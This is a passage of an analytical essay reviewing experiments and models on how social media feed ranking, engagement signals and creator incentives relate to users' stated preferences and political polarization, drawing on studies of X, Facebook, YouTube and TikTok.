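An invented example shows why this could mislead researchers. Tom follows 40 accounts, none of them political. X's ranked feed shows him posts by three conservative activists, and he likes them enough to follow all three. A year later, he joins an experiment that switches him to a chronological feed. The activists post several times a day, so he keeps seeing them, and his opinions don't change. The researchers correctly find that turning off the algorithm made no difference to Tom, but they would be wrong to conclude that it never had, because it led him to follow the activists.

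The best evidence for this explanation is that using the ranked feed changed what people's chronological feeds contained. At the end of the study, the researchers recorded the chronological feeds of some participants, including people who had been using the ranked feed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched.

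This affects how to read much of the evidence for the demand-side reply. Neither Chen's data on subscribers nor Hosseinmardi's bots could rule out that recommendations had originally led people to their favourite channels, which the experiment on X shows a feed can do.

It is harder to say whether the algorithm gave people new tastes or only helped them find accounts they would always have liked. Tom might be like viewer 8 in the earlier example, whose opinions stayed the same when she changed channels. The shift in policy views suggests that the algorithm did more than help people find accounts, since they also gave different answers about inflation, crime and Ukraine. This is some of the best experimental evidence for endogenous preferences, although the experiment lasted only seven weeks and did not measure what people would choose to read if they started afresh on another platform.

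The explanation has some weak points. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing different people. The two groups had also chosen their original feeds, and people who go out of their way to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they accept that personality could explain some of it.

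The figures on follows also come from a small group, the 556 participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names. The difference in the share who followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The results for conservative activists are statistically stronger, but a larger study would be welcome.

Gauthier and colleagues think the Meta experiments may have found no effect on attitudes because users keep following the same accounts after the ranking is switched off. They point out that political polarization fell when researchers paid people to leave Facebook altogether in 2018. Leaving removes the followed accounts along with the ranking. But it also removes friends' arguments, group chats and everything else on Facebook, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A direct test would switch ranking on for Facebook users who had never had it, but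 probably few such users remain.

### Experiments that change what the ranking favours

Researchers can also leave ranking on and change what it promotes. In a 2025 experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. This did not require X's cooperation. After ten days, the changes had shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

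Gauthier and colleagues found no change in partisan hostility when they switched X's own algorithm on or off. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi's team, who picked out the posts most likely to affect that hostility, while switching between X's feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment. An experiment can show that a different ranking would improve people's attitudes without showing that the existing ranking had made them worse.

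Stray and colleagues tested five alternative feed algorithms on 9,386 Facebook, X and Reddit users from September 2024 to February 2025. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, for example, and another added news from a range of sources. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and how warmly they felt towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past few decades, so the effect is roughly equal to reversing two and a half years of growth.

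The effect was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations, and only two of the five alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, which suggests that at least on X, other rankings could also hold people's attention.

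William Brady led an experiment on Bluesky that compared engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. His team recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats around the 2024 election and built its own feeds, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that people who used the engagement-based feed also overestimated how hostile the parties were to each other.

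The Bluesky result is useful because the researchers knew what their algorithm was optimizing, whereas nobody outside X knows what X's algorithm optimizes. The result supports the argument that ranking by engagement can by itself increase contentious material. It doesn't establish that users disliked the extra outrage, although Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people on the less contentious feeds still had a positive experience.

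All of these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people, so they miss effects that would appear only if a whole platform changed, including effects on what producers choose to make. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate some of these effects by simulating Italian political Twitter from 2018 to 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets and audiences became less segregated, changes that no experiment on individual attitudes would have detected.

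But in their model, a user can retweet only politicians and outlets that she retweeted the month before. The simulation therefore leaves out the discovery of new ones, which Gauthier and colleagues found to be important, and it may understate the effect of ranking over time.

The best experimental evidence on the other side comes from researchers who tried to polarize people. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. They recommended a balanced selection of videos to some participants and a slanted one to others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had little effect on policy views.

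This is strong evidence against versions of the rabbit-hole story that seem to require a few biased recommendations to transform someone's politics in one sitting. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, because the participants could not build up subscriptions that would keep supplying similar videos for months, which seems to be how the algorithm's influence lasted on X.

Users behaved differently in an experiment that removed toxic posts than in Kalra's. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it secretly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from one of two groups, removing about 7% of everything those users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and their time on other websites,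 mostly social media, rose by 1.8 minutes a day.

This resembles what happened on TipTop, where the heaviest viewers of toxic posts used the app less and seem to have gone elsewhere. But here the posts and comments that people wrote also became less toxic, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. By contrast, TipTop users mostly kept forwarding the same kind of material when their feeds changed.

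What people see in their feeds may affect how they comment more than what they forward. People write many of their rudest comments in reply to other rude comments, so someone who sees fewer insults has fewer to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fewer arguments to join rather than any change in what people enjoy.

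## Whether engagement shows what people want

Most of the evidence for the demand-side critique, including the work of Hosseinmardi's team and Kalra, relies on inferring people's tastes from their behaviour. Economists call these inferred tastes revealed preferences, as distinct from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Clicks and watch time are good evidence of demand if the two kinds of preference usually agree. If they often differ, defenders of the critique still need to show that people want what they click on and watch.

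Suppose users click on item A 60% of the times they see it, and later give it an average rating of 2 out of 5. They click on item B 30% of the time and rate it 4. A system that ranks by click rate puts A first, and more click data would not change that order.

Whether A does any harm depends on how high an item must be rated to be worth a user's time. Suppose an item rated 3 is about as good as whatever else the user would have been doing. Showing A 100 times then leaves users 60 points worse off, because each of the 60 clicks falls one point short, while showing B 100 times leaves them 30 points better off. But if the break-even rating is 1, A leaves them 60 points better off and B leaves them 90 points better off. The click-ranker still picks the worse item in that case, but users are no worse off for using it.

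### Two selves and one set of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how a platform can misjudge what users want from their engagement, even if its owners care only about making users happy. They compare the owners to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host sees the empty bowl and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

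In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen hooks the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may have trouble leaving.

The model has four main quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
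- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The second lasts for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The reflective self gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

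items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the user expects the net benefit to be negative, she stays away. With invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
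| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The changes in the second and third rows both raise viewing from 10 items to 14, but one helps the user and the other hurts her. A company that measured only viewing would count them as equal successes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, viewing peaks at 20 items. Anything more moreish makes her go "cold turkey", as she has in the last row, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

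They don't conclude that engagement is always misleading, because moreish content may also be more valuable. In that case, viewing and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model also partly supports defenders of the platforms. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit, nobody uses a site that she expects to make her worse off. Bad ranking means that she gets less out of the site than she could have. But this depends on users predicting their own behaviour correctly, which people seem only partly able to do.

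The model also assumes that users have fixed tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person gets from future consumption. Their model therefore supports Altman's complaint about short-term and long-term preferences, but not Russell's claim that recommenders change what people want.

### Wants, shoulds and the cost of steering

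*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge et al., 2023), a short article that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan co-wrote, makes the same case with psychological evidence. It distinguishes "wants", the most rewarding choices right now, from "shoulds", the most rewarding in the long run. According to the article, Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix recommends. A recommender records what people choose in the moment, so it mostly learns their wants.

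They also argue that the same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who values learning about the economy might read sports news after work because it is all she can handle, or because her friends like to talk about sport. But this example only partly supports their argument, because if sports news is all she can handle after work, it may be what she should get then.

Browsing records are better evidence of what people want when the recorded behaviour took more thought. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook in which an algorithm trained on the posts people read in their feeds was more biased against other social groups than one trained on whom people had chosen as friends. Similarly, subscribing to a YouTube channel is better evidence of a considered preference than letting the next video play, and subscribers accounted for most of the extremist viewing in Chen's study.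 The difference between what people click on and what they want therefore probably weakens the demand-side reply least for committed extremists, who are its best example, and most for ordinary users whose feeds fill up with political fights they never subscribed to.

People who dislike their feeds might be able to train them by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard that would be. It assumes that a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, but the impulsive self decides for how long.

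One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. To add some numbers, suppose she always accepts calm tracks and listens to five before stopping, but listens to 20 when she accepts one of the singer's. If she accepts the singer's tracks 30% of the time, offering them produces an average of six tracks, so a service that maximizes listening will offer them instead of calm music. Calm music becomes the better choice for the service only if she declines the singer's tracks more than 75% of the time.

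Each refusal also means missing music that she would have somewhat enjoyed. Training the service therefore means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, and Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others get whatever suits the service. Training is also harder because the service at first treats a new user as similar to its other listeners.

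The remedy in the model is a small button that does nothing for users except show that they object. Users who have it need much less foresight. The button works because clicking it is a slight nuisance, so people would not bother unless they meant it.

This is a theoretical result about a simplified algorithm that learns only from whether people engage. Real platforms record much more and already have buttons for rejecting posts. But the result still undermines the argument that people must be content with their feeds because they haven't retrained them.

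### How Twitter users rated their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023, who took part 1,730 times in total, according to a summary by Pandey and Milli. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw all of these in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

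The figures below compare the ranked tweets with the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
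| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for them, so ranking by engagement partly reflects what people want. But on politics, where the algorithm picked much angrier tweets, it did worse than sorting by recency. The difference of 0.18 is not huge, but sorting by recency is far simpler than the system Twitter's engineers had built to find tweets users would like. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on political tweets, engagement and stated preference favored different feeds.

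The comparison may understate the problem, because the ranked feed may have led users to some of the accounts in their chronological feeds. But participants had to consider every tweet, while users can normally scroll quickly past an annoying one. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated most highly out of about 20. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

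When users had time to think about what they wanted to see, they cut out their opponents' posts and kept their own side's insults. Some of the demand for partisan hostility therefore survives reflection, which is broadly consistent with the demand-side reply. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook audit found the opposite, with more deliberate choices being less biased. They suggest that people may favour their own political side on purpose, but not their own race or religion.

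The pool of tweets was narrow, though, because Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. It may have included few polite tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by preferring the less hostile ones, the feed was much less hostile and contained no more tweets from the reader's own side.

### Angry replies on X

Milli's study measured the gap between engagement and stated preference but could not show which kinds of engagement caused it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and collected posts from each user's ranked and chronological feeds. The users filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition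 and hedonism. The researchers then used an AI model to identify the values each post expressed.

Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values. But the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values than posts that agreed with them.

The researchers found that likes and reposts generally matched users' values, but replies often did not, because people wrote them to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

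A few replies could dominate a feed if the software gives them enough weight. Suppose a user likes 93 posts that she agrees with and replies to seven that annoy her. If a reply counts as much as 20 likes (an invented figure), her replies count for 140 and her likes for 93. Her feed then moves towards posts that annoy her, even though she liked about 13 times as many posts as she replied to.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. Most of the engagement was friendly, and the trouble seems to have come from how X weighted different kinds of engagement. This is a problem for reading demand from engagement, because likes and replies by the same person revealed different preferences, and somebody at X had to decide which to count more.

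The study is observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The researchers go further than their data allow when they call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun" in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*. But they have support from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that its reply predictor had been the biggest cause of "ragebait". Bier said that the company had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X has confirmed that figure, and Bier had more interest in announcing that the problem was solved than in admitting that it had existed.

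The conflict with users' values was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats more often reply to posts they object to. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, mentions another possible explanation in its report on the study, which is that posts popular across X tended to fit Republican values better. An algorithm that promoted popular posts would then have suited Republicans, whatever Democrats replied to.

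Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read. A woman who cares about tolerance may want to see intolerant posts so that she can argue with them. Milli asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them, which is a better test of preference. Both studies found a mismatch, which makes the finding more convincing than if it came from only one of them.

### Heavy users and what they tell pollsters

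Polls about feeds in general give less consistent results. In September 2026, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

The heaviest users see the most algorithmic recommendations, so their approval is evidence in the algorithms' favour. But they would also be expected to approve if people who like these feeds use them more, or if people get used to them. Age may also be part of the explanation. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds and 30% did not, while only 16% of older adults preferred them.

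People can like a feed and still want less of it. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* reports that 46% of British social media users want to cut down, including 67% of those who spend three hours or more a day on it. However, the polls on liking feeds and on cutting down come from different countries, so they don't show that the same people hold both opinions.

### Limits, payments and traps

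Economists generally prefer to observe what people do when something is at stake rather than rely on what they say. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and the limits substantially reduced use. A person whose wishes never conflicted would not need a limit, because she could stop whenever she liked.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also find that people are partly unaware of these problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. This is evidence against the assumption in Kleinberg's model that a far-sighted, reflective self visits a site only when the visit is worth it.

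According to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, participants said the treatments made them less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate. An earlier experiment that Morewedge and colleagues cite had a similar result. People paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards and said they felt better.

The 31% figure depends on a model of how people make decisions, and if it is right, more than two-thirds of use has some other cause. It also concerns the amount of use rather than the content. Someone who wants to spend 37 fewer minutes on Instagram might want to cut political fights or cooking videos. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking, and people also had trouble turning off television, which had no personalized ranking.

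In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied another reason people might use a product without benefiting from it. According to a Brookings (2026) brief, almost all of the college students in their experiment who used TikTok and Instagram were willing to pay for access, yet many wished the platforms did not exist.

People can use TikTok and still prefer that nobody had it, if being the only person without it is worse. The working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* estimated that students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok while their friends stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Being left out was therefore $87 worse than nobody using the app. For Instagram, students wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $10 for everyone to leave.

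The usual measure of a product's value to its customers takes everyone else's behaviour as given, so it includes only the $59. By that measure, both platforms made students better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues included the harm to people who stay away, the result was negative. In the working paper, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed.

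This is strong evidence that a person can choose a product freely, pay for it and still be worse off because it exists. But it isn't evidence against recommenders in particular, because an Instagram with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way if their friends were on it. College students are also unusually likely to care about missing out on what their friends are doing.

### What defenders say in reply

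Platforms' defenders have several good responses. One is that people answer surveys in ways that make them look good. Hardly anyone tells a researcher that they want to see more insults and fewer documentaries, and the highbrow films on those Netflix watch lists may show how people like to think of themselves.

The objection has some force against questionnaires about values. It also applies to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), which is based on interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. They said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce flattering answers, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person, and the participants picked better sources than a feed built to maximize engagement would. But it is easy to recommend serious journalism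 to someone else. The researchers had also excluded the four people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is.

The objection is weaker against Milli's ratings, because people trying to look good would presumably not have kept the attacks on their opponents. It fails against Allcott's limits and Bursztyn's payments, which held people to their choices. The evidence that many people use social media more than they want to is therefore quite secure, but the evidence that they want different content depends more on what they say.

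A second reply is that people use a platform less when it stops ranking posts. TipTop users spent about a third less time on the app when it chose their posts at random, and if ranking had been exploiting them, the argument goes, they should have welcomed the change. But in Kleinberg's model, use falls whether the posts become less valuable or less moreish.

How often people open the app could help tell these apart. In the model, less moreish posts would shorten visits but would not make the reflective self less willing to open the app. If people opened it less often, that would suggest they had lost something they valued. Even this test would be imperfect, because people also open apps out of habit. Total time on the app, the figure defenders usually cite, can't settle the question.

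Defenders have a stronger case if they claim only that some ranking is better than none. Users in Milli's study slightly preferred the ranked tweets, and a random feed is worse than almost any other. But this doesn't justify the particular weights that X or Facebook uses, since the alternative rankings that Stray's team tested held people's attention about as well.

Behaviour on X gives defenders a better argument. In YouGov polling, 46% of Americans say they prefer chronological feeds, but only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment were using X's chronological feed when it began. Changing feeds takes far less effort than the patient training in Shirali's model. Some of the 46% may not care much, and others may never have changed the default. People tend to stick with defaults even in much more important matters, such as saving for retirement.

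The hardest reply to answer is that overriding people's choices in favor of their reflective preferences is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, an assumption that no experiment could confirm. If a man enjoys an evening of celebrity feuds and says the next morning that he should have read a novel, his choice in the evening may better reflect what he wants. Reflective preferences can also come from snobbery, guilt or what other people expect.

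Still, much of what critics propose wouldn't override people's choices. Participants in Allcott's experiment set their own limits. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose how much weight their feeds should give to different values. Across experiments with 141 and 250 people, they were able to build feeds that reflected those choices and were very different from engagement-based feeds. A second Brookings (2026) brief, on the research by Allcott and colleagues, recommends policies that help people act on their own long-run preferences. If people had such controls and didn't use them, the defenders' case would be much stronger.

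Another problem with the charge of paternalism is that a company that ranks by engagement also selects among people's choices. If an X user likes 93 posts and replies angrily to seven, the company decides which of those 100 choices to act on. The charge is fairer against a regulator who would decide for everyone that outrage is bad for them, since users in Milli's study asked for a good deal of it when given time to think.

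## How ranking changes what gets produced, and whose demand counts

Ranking also affects the people who make videos and posts, because they see what succeeds and make more of it. They can't see people's tastes directly, only views, likes and comments, which depend partly on what the ranking system showed. The simplest supply-and-demand story, in which people have tastes and producers satisfy them, leaves out this influence.

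Suppose a vlogger makes a calm video and an angry one. Of the people who see each video recommended, 10% watch the calm one and 12% watch the angry one. If the site recommends each to 1,000 people, they get 100 and 120 views. But if it recommends the angry one to 5,000 people because it gets more clicks, that video gets 600 views and looks six times as popular as the calm one, though people are only 1.2 times as likely to watch it. The vlogger concludes that her audience wants anger and stops making calm videos. Viewers who preferred the calm ones then have less to choose from, so their later viewing looks like demand for anger too.

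### Munger's revised theory

Kevin Munger, who helped develop the supply-and-demand account of YouTube, has since moved away from the simple version of it. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) argues that "demand creates its own supply". YouTube shows creators how many people viewed, liked and commented on each video, and creators adapt to those numbers. Viewers respond to the new videos, and creators and viewers can radicalize each other. Munger and Phillips had described a similar process in small communities of committed fans, but the book makes it the main explanation of radicalization on YouTube.

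Munger expects the process to change creators more than viewers. YouTube is a small part of what most viewers watch, read and hear, while a creator's living may depend on audience numbers. A channel that relies on donations also has good reason to please its richest and most devoted fans, whatever its other viewers think.

Donors' influence on hosts complicates the claim that extreme videos exist because people want them. A host who moves to the right to please donors is meeting a demand, but only from some of his audience. Newcomers then find a more extreme host than the one who first attracted those donors.

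Munger's clearest example of demand creating supply is a flood of apparently automated children's videos on YouTube, which the writer James Bridle described in 2017. In some of them, Peppa Pig ate her father or drank bleach. Munger argues that hardly any of these nonsense videos would have existed without view counts to guide their makers. Very young children tapped on the pictures and YouTube counted the taps as views, but it would be odd to say that the children had wanted what the videos showed.

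Munger still rejects the rabbit-hole story, and he thinks YouTube would matter to politics under many different recommendation algorithms. The process he describes doesn't require a recommender, since creators on a site with only chronological feeds could still chase likes. But a recommender can make the numbers more misleading, as it did for the vlogger.

### Independent and affiliated channels

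Munger compares 1,802 independent political channels with 403 tied to organizations such as news companies, universities and political parties. The data cover more than 15 years and about 1.4 million videos. Independent creators should depend more on devoted fans, so Munger expected their viewers to be more engaged.

Independent channels got more likes per view than affiliated channels with similar politics, whether left-wing, centrist or right-wing. They generally got more comments per view too, though the left- and right-wing affiliated channels caught up in median comments per view. On right-wing affiliated channels, the median rose from about 0.4 comments per 100 views in 2015 to 1.2 at the end of the period.

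These figures show that independent channels have keener audiences, but not that the channels changed to please them. Each channel has a single political label, based on its most recent videos, so Dave Rubin's channel is labelled right-wing throughout, even though he moved from the centre to the right. The comparison therefore can't detect the kind of change the theory predicts, and Munger presents it as description rather than proof of cause.

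In an earlier research plan for the Social Science Research Council, Munger proposed a better test, checking whether viewers' comments predict what a channel says in later videos. He thought the answer should affect policy. If committed ideologues make most of the extreme videos, YouTube would need to demote or ban them, but if most of the makers want money, it could stop paying for those videos.

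Chandio and Nithyanand's similar test found weak evidence that producers mostly lead their audiences, which does not support Munger's argument. In his newsletter, Munger says his model suggests that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. He is more cautious in the book, where he does not try to estimate whether supply or demand matters more.

Munger also found that the 100 most-viewed channels received 49% of all views, and that channels' popularity rankings usually changed little from year to year. He thinks this stability limits how much any one factor, including the algorithm, can matter. But the same channels could stay on top while all of them became angrier.

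### What experiments on readers leave out

David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, makes a similar argument about ranking in a November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and that over time this changes what is available for anyone to read. Experiments could therefore find small effects on individual readers even if ranking has large effects on the supply of posts.

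Suppose that 20% of political posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking. Politicians then learn that angry posts spread further, and the share rises to 40%. The ranked feed slightly favours angry posts, so they make up 45% of the political posts people see. Researchers switch some users to a chronological feed, where the share is 40%, and find a difference of five percentage points. But ranking has raised exposure by 25 points for users who kept the ranked feed. The experiment misses most of this increase because both groups see posts by politicians who have already adapted to ranking.

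Clementson's point is a good reason not to treat the Meta experiments as a measure of everything ranking does, but it doesn't show that the effect they miss is large. If angry posts barely change anyone's mind, doubling their number may not change many minds either. The increase could still matter, because people have to live with politicians who attack each other more, whether or not the attacks persuade anyone.

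### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented case of producers responding to ranking followed Facebook's 2018 switch to Meaningful Social Interactions. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to bring friends and family closer and improve users' well-being. Internal documents show the company was also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on documents describing Facebook's internal points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected.

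In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the change was rewarding divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments had counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes before any adjustment. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but his example was a BuzzFeed post that had done well.

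Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), European politicians told the company that the change had altered politics "for the worse", and Polish parties described a "social civil war" online.

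This is fairly good evidence that the change affected what some parties posted, but poor evidence of how much. The evidence is Facebook employees' summaries of what unnamed parties said about themselves, and the 80% is an estimate rather than a published count of posts. Parties may also prefer to blame an algorithm for how nasty their posts are. Still, the employees had little reason to invent complaints about their company's product, and they heard similar ones from Taiwan and India.

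Outside data are less informative about the cause:

- The tracking company NewsWhip found, about 14 months after the change, that divisive topics had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many publishers' pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that this content might have risen without help from the algorithm.
- The security company Constella Intelligence found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. But the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier anyway.
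- A study of American party pages found a shift that favoured Republicans, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. It came towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the change, and the researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence, but they concern what spread rather than what people produced. The new algorithm favoured posts predicted to draw shares and comments as they passed from user to user. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if that meant a material loss of meaningful interactions.

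Facebook responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the parties claimed something narrower. Polish voters' tastes probably didn't change suddenly in 2018, so if a party became much more negative because Facebook changed its formula, its posts can't have simply reflected what voters wanted.

The demand-side reply is partly right, because the attacks worked only if people responded to them. But people don't always want more of what they respond to. In summer 2018, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

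### When a tenth of users supply 40% of the clicks

Even if every click were a sincere request for more, some people would make many more requests than others. Suppose ten of a site's 100 users click on 12 items a day each, and the other 90 click on two. The ten heavy users make 120 of the 300 daily clicks, so a tenth of the users supply 40% of the signal.

Suppose also that 60% of the heavy users' clicks are on hostile posts, compared with 20% of everyone else's. Hostile posts then get 72 + 36 = 108 of the 300 clicks, or 36%. If all users were weighted equally, hostile posts' share would be 24%.

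Total clicks describe what frequent users want better than what the average user wants. A defender could reply that markets always work like this. A café caters more to someone who comes in twice a day than to someone who comes in once a month, and nobody finds this sinister.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models how keen users can change what others see. The model, first circulated in October 2025, gives each user and news article one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list and click on an article. They prefer articles that match their politics and articles near the top. After clicking, they can "highlight" the article, which stands for liking or sharing it.

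A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a highlighted click adds 1 + η points, where η is the platform's reward for active engagement. At the highest setting, η is 100, so one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary ones. The platform keeps separate lists for the left, the centre and the right. A click by someone outside a group counts 1 − λ times as much on that group's list, where λ is the degree of personalization. Everyone sees the same list if λ is 0, and each list depends only on its own group's clicks if λ is 1.

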